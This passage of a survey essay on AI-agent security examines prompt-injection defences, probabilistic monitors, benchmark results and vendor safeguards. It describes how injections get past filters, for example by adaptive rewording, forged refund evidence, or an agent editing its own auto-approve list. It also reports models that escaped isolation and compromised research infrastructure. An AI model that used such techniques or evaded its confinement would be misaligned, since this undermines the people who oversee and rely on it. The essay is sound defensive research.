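The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently revokes certain tools the first time the agent reads untrusted text. If those include every tool an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure for every plan. Revoking the tools after that first read would leave the attacker an opening. Under this monitor, the agent could not complete the Project X task, because it has to send email after reading untrusted text. Relative security doesn't count this as a failure, because the reference agent loses the same tool, so even a monitor that blocks everything is relatively secure.

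The definition also does not account for how much information leaks. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the outsider could have used the plan's replies to tell any two secrets apart with a well-chosen guess. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

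The paper models randomness by letting the attacker choose how and when the model obeys. A theorem that holds for every such choice also holds when the model's behavior is random, as long as whether it obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. This is a substantial restriction, because a real model often has both the secrets and the monitor's refusals in its context. The paper doesn't cover probabilistic guarantees.

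### Bounding the risk of a session

Sometimes the facts that a policy depends on are themselves uncertain. Nobody can be certain whether a long document contains personal data, for example, so a monitor may have to rely on a detector that is sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action would break the policy, and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

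In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these facts are independent, the chance of sending something sensitive is

$$0.09 + 0.2 - (0.09 \times 0.2) = 27.2\%.$$

But the tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that file A contains, which would raise the 0.09 to 0.1. It may also fail only when file B is harmless, which would remove the overlap. The worst case is then 30%. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one if it assumed independence. The assumption can underestimate risk by much more than this. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming independence lowers the estimated failure rate from 10% to 1%, but a tool that missed a name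 the first time will probably miss it again.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that they proved never underestimates the worst case. They tested it on recorded sequences of commands, including this comparison on 197 sequences from the benchmark Intercode with a risk limit of 50%:

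| Method | Share of blocked actions that exceeded the limit | Share of actions over the limit that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast worst-case bound | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 97.9% | 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 100% | 70.2% |
| Separate yes-or-no cutoff for each fact | 100% | 70.2% |

The new method took about 0.2 seconds per sequence on average, compared with one second for Praline.

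These results show that the fast calculation is accurate, but not that it prevents leaks. The tests used randomly generated probabilities and compared the calculation with the exact worst-case risk, not with whether anything sensitive got out. They also left out the more complicated sequences, for which the exact risk could not be computed.

The guarantee depends on its starting probabilities, such as a detector's failure rate. An engineer can estimate this rate by testing the detector, and zero failures in 100 independent trials support a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3%. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change these rates, either because the detector reads only trusted input or because it resists manipulation. They don't test this assumption, which is doubtful whenever a stranger writes the text that the detector reads.

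The worst case also becomes less useful as a session grows. Merging twenty files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive gives an upper limit of 100% on the chance that the result is sensitive, so the monitor would block it even if every file were harmless.

### Whether to accept probabilistic components

The best argument for accepting probabilistic guarantees is that a deterministic monitor often hides the same uncertainty. For example, a rule might block outside calls that depend on confidential messages, and a detector might give two messages probabilities of 45% and 25% of being confidential. A deterministic monitor might use a cutoff of 50%, treat both messages as not confidential and allow the call. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if they are independent, and could be as high as 70%, so keeping the probabilities leads to a better decision than rounding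 each one to zero.

Probabilistic checks can also reduce harm. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability of each relevant fact, then combines the estimates with explicit logical rules. On the XSTest benchmark, the guarded model complied with 0.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 22.0% without the guard and 6.0% when another model acted as the judge. But it also refused 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 5.2% with the judge. Developers can inspect the rules and decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

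The argument against such a guarantee starts with the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a processor that usually, but not always, blocks the execution of data. They consider provable defences on such a foundation "challenging—perhaps impossible".

Statistical guarantees don't remove this objection. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a developer can calibrate a judge to keep its average miss rate below a chosen limit, though sometimes only by blocking everything. As with Sightline, the limit doesn't cover attackers whose text differs from the calibration data. The monitor also changes which cases the judge receives, because an agent tries something else after a refusal. An error rate measured on recorded sessions may therefore be wrong for a live agent.

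I think the objection is decisive when a probabilistic component is the only thing preventing serious harm, but not when ordinary code limits the damage its mistakes can do. Suppose code caps an agent's total payments at $200 per month, and a model reviews each payment within that cap. An attacker may get past the model after two attempts or twenty, but can't take more than $200 that month.

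## Evidence from incidents, benchmarks and products

It is hard to say how much a spending cap or any of the other mechanisms would help against real attackers. Security researchers have broken into many commercial agents, but most tests of defences use simulated tools, and vendors have published very little about how well their defences work in practice.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven attacks on working products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the coding agent Devin. For each one, it identifies the security principles that the product violated:

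| Principle | What it requires | Attacks involving a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy permits | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the parts that confine it | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misread prompts and misconfigure rules | 2 |

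Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp lacked tamper resistance because it kept its list of automatically approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit. Injected text could make the agent add an entry to the list, and the attacker's command would then run on the developer's machine without anyone approving it. The paper's remedy is to make the file read-only for the agent and have a person approve any change.

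The paper argues that the classic principles could have prevented many of these attacks. The researchers did not test this by adding the missing protection to each product and repeating the attack, or measure how much legitimate work the protection would have blocked. Some of the remedies do not exist yet. For example, one attack led ChatGPT's browsing agent, Operator, to copy a user's personal details from one website to another. The paper recommends sandboxing or information-flow control for this, but says that building such a mechanism for language models is still an open problem.

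The counts can't show how common each fault is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, and reflect what he looked for in 2024 and 2025. Information flow failures appear in all eleven almost by definition, since a prompt injection is untrusted text influencing what an agent does. Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The written account of an attack on the code editor Cursor cites failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance as well, but the paper's table omits both.

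### When an undefended agent scores zero

A benchmark can run the same attack with and without a defence, which a review of past incidents can't do. But the comparison is only informative if the attack succeeds without the defence, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks no longer succeed on some current models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them in the multi-agent version without any defence, so these attacks can't distinguish a good defence from a useless one on that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general robustness.

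Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) show in *The Devil is in the Context* that such a score can understate an agent's vulnerability. They ran 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace suite on GPT-5.6 Luna, and no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. They then had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of calling for a different tool. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. With CaMeL, one succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete suspicious text, three succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks.

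Forty cases are too few to rank CaMeL above PromptArmor on security, and the rewritten attacks did not target either defence. But the rewritten attacks do show that the original result of zero depended on the kind of attack.

Chang and colleagues also classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user could see the injected text and whether it tried to alter the agent's memory. Taking the properties two at a time gives 144 possible combinations, and 19 of these appear in none of the benchmarks. Fifteen of these 19 are among the 36 combinations of the rarer properties. A benchmark with thousands of cases may therefore test a few kinds of attack repeatedly.

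Attack success rates are also limited because they record only what the agent did. Two agents that ignore every injection in a test get the same score, even if only one of them has permission to delete a mailbox and could still do so later. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible.

### False information about the task in hand

Most benchmark attacks try to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which the attacker instead corrupts the task the user requested. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the platform's order record determines the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99 and supports this with, among other things, an invented policy on repair costs. The requested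 task already calls for a refund, so the attacker doesn't need the agent to call an unexpected tool.

They tested seven defences with five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. These are some of the averages:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| User's request repeated after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
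| Language model that removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL, with policies on values | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent had little effect because the task required the tool, and nobody could write a rule with the correct amount until the agent had read the order record. In a closer analysis of two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted.

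CaMeL's policies required values such as the amount and the recipient to come from trusted fields, which is the right kind of rule for this attack. But an agent that finishes only about one task in eight has few chances to issue a wrong refund, so the 1.3% figure probably makes the rule look more effective than it is. The researchers also wrote their own policies and trust labels for CaMeL, and a different set might have allowed the agent to finish more tasks.

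The filter that removes suspected injections was better at stopping direct orders such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99", which succeeded 2.4% of the time, than plain false statements about the current situation, which succeeded 12.1% of the time. The landlord's forged notice misled models in the same way.

Results can also depend heavily on how a defence is adapted to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and a version of Progent on agents that work through a command shell, and neither measurably improved security. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. The semantic gap is a likely reason neither defence helped.

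### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack also gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured this advantage for ten defences. Its automated attacker revises each injection over six rounds and learns only whether earlier versions worked.

On GPT-4o-mini, attack success against PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. Success against DRIFT, which combines a plan derived from the user's request with a language model that screens tool results, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Five defences had very low attack success rates on the fixed attack, and Progent was the only one of them whose rate did not rise. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models.

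This pattern supports a central claim behind the older mechanisms, that rewording an attack helps it get past software that judges the wording but helps much less against software that checks the requested action. However, the test used a fairly weak attacker and an old model, GPT-4o-mini.

Ma and colleagues also found that, with no defence, attacks succeeded more often when the user's request left more to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, 63.9% when some details, such as the amount on a bill, had to come from outside content, and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to that content. Progent and DRIFT kept success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. One reason is that a request such as "do everything on my to-do list" often led them to permit only tools that read data,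 which would also stop the agent from doing much of the list.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with human attackers, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply showed no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the rates are better evidence of what is possible than of how often attacks succeed in daily use.

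The organisers have since repeated the contest several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they have also started a bug bounty for production agents, meaning models together with the software vendors ship around them. Such bounties could produce better evidence about complete products than tests of a model alone.

By autumn 2026, attacks collected in the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. The attacker consists of 16 AI agents that share what they learn and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios and every attempt in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted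 the attacker in 10 scenarios, and three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, resisted in one each.

The goal in each scenario was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. A model might have refused something openly malicious, and the researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures do not measure how often the attacker could cause harm. A plan written from the user's request would probably have excluded the unrelated call. The experiment therefore used the kind of attack that control-flow integrity handles best, but did not test that defence. The refund cases are much harder for a fixed plan, but nobody in that study adapted the attacks to the defence being tested.

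A low success rate can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier attack models, trained by trial and error, found no successful injections against frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), also trained by trial and error, had some success against every model it trained against and did substantially better than human testers.

### What vendors have released

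Microsoft has gone furthest in describing a product version of one of the five mechanisms. Its *Information-flow control* explains how the company is adding the ideas behind FIDES to its agent software. Microsoft claims that labels and a policy engine outside the model provide guarantees that people can audit. In its account, a rule that "untrusted data can never influence a consequential action" would end prompt injection, and a rule on who may receive data would prevent leaks.

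In one of Microsoft's examples, an outsider opens an issue in a company's public GitHub repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for an employee could read the issue and the private repository, then post the private information in a public comment. With labels, reading the issue marks the agent's context as untrusted, and reading the private repository marks it as private. The policy blocks the agent from posting publicly when its context has both labels.

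The second example has no attacker. Priya sends Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, emails Alex to ask about them. If Alex's agent reads both emails and drafts a reply, only Alex may read the draft, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. A detector for malicious instructions would find none in these emails.

Developers can use parts of this now. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for it that users must turn on. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a module that works much like FIDES. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, can attach labels to the data it returns.

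The guarantee currently covers less than the general claim suggests, because Copilot CLI applies policies only to selected GitHub tools. Microsoft acknowledges that it does not yet cover every tool or support other servers that use the protocol, so the product lacks complete mediation even if the method is sound. The labels are also coarse, since GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted. The policy in the first example therefore wouldn't recognise an attack planted there through a colleague's stolen account. Microsoft gives no figures for attacks stopped, tasks blocked or approvals requested in everyday use, and the published FIDES results come from benchmarks.

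Coding agents more often rely on permission rules and sandboxes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining permission rules, a model that assesses actions, and an optional sandbox enforced by the operating system. These layers differ in what they can guarantee. A correctly configured sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, regardless of why the model issued it. A permission rule is equally strict about the calls it covers, but its protection depends on how well the list of calls was chosen, as the `ping` attack showed. The model that assesses actions will sometimes be wrong, so its reliability can only be expressed as an error rate.

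Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Tests by outsiders, including the earlier audit of three coding agents, provide some evidence on that.

### Are robust models enough?

Some people argue that developers should make models robust instead of adding external defences. This argument has become more persuasive as models have improved. Several frontier models resist nearly all the standard attacks and still do their work as well as before, while the strictest external defences block a large share of legitimate tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that external controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful.

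It replies that a model should not be the only barrier, because authorisation would then depend on how the model interprets ambiguous language, some of which an attacker may have written. The model's behaviour can also change between runs or after a small change to its input.

The third reason is that measured robustness depends on the attacker, as experiments by Kurakin and colleagues show. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every scenario when three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, but only 87% when it ran the attack itself. A rule that limits payments to known accounts doesn't weaken as attackers get more persuasive, although they may also get better at finding mistakes in the rule or in the software that enforces it.

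Robust models are still valuable because they can resist attacks that a monitor can't detect. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, undefended agents avoided the harmful outcome 83% of the time, and adding Progent barely raised that rate. No rule about tools can determine whether a buyer's account of a refund policy is true, but a good model can check it against the order record.

How much external protection an agent needs depends on the harm a mistake could cause. A robust model may be enough for an agent that only drafts replies for a person to read and send, but relying on the model alone is much harder to justify when the agent can empty a bank account.

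### Will capable models get past any enclosure?

A different objection is that external defences will also fail, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

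*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this was a failure to apply the principles along the whole boundary, and identifies violations of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow. On this view, the incident shows that enclosures need to be better, not that they can't work. The paper also argues that explicit policies have advantages over a model's good behaviour. People can read the rules, trace a decision to one of them, and check the enforcing software against a specification. Tightening a policy also keeps every earlier prohibition in place, whereas retraining a model may undo behaviour that developers wanted to keep.

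This reply is only partly convincing. Tightening a policy helps only if the software enforces it correctly, which the objection disputes. An agent trying to escape looks for actions the software fails to check, and a stricter list of permitted actions doesn't remove those flaws. The paper acknowledges that building and validating a complete boundary is difficult, especially when it relies on large, general-purpose services.

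After the researchers testing the Tether monitor repaired its gaps, their attacking model found no more, but a stronger model might. Proofs can rule out whole classes of flaws, but they are practical only for fairly small components. These limits are a good reason to keep the trusted computing base small, share as few services as possible between agents, and keep the most valuable credentials entirely out of the agents' reach.

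The risk that an agent will escape is a poor reason to remove its sandbox, since an agent that could break out could reach the same systems more easily without one. The exception is when a sandbox makes its owners overconfident. If a company gives an agent production passwords only because it is sandboxed, a flaw in the sandbox can cause damage the company would otherwise have avoided.
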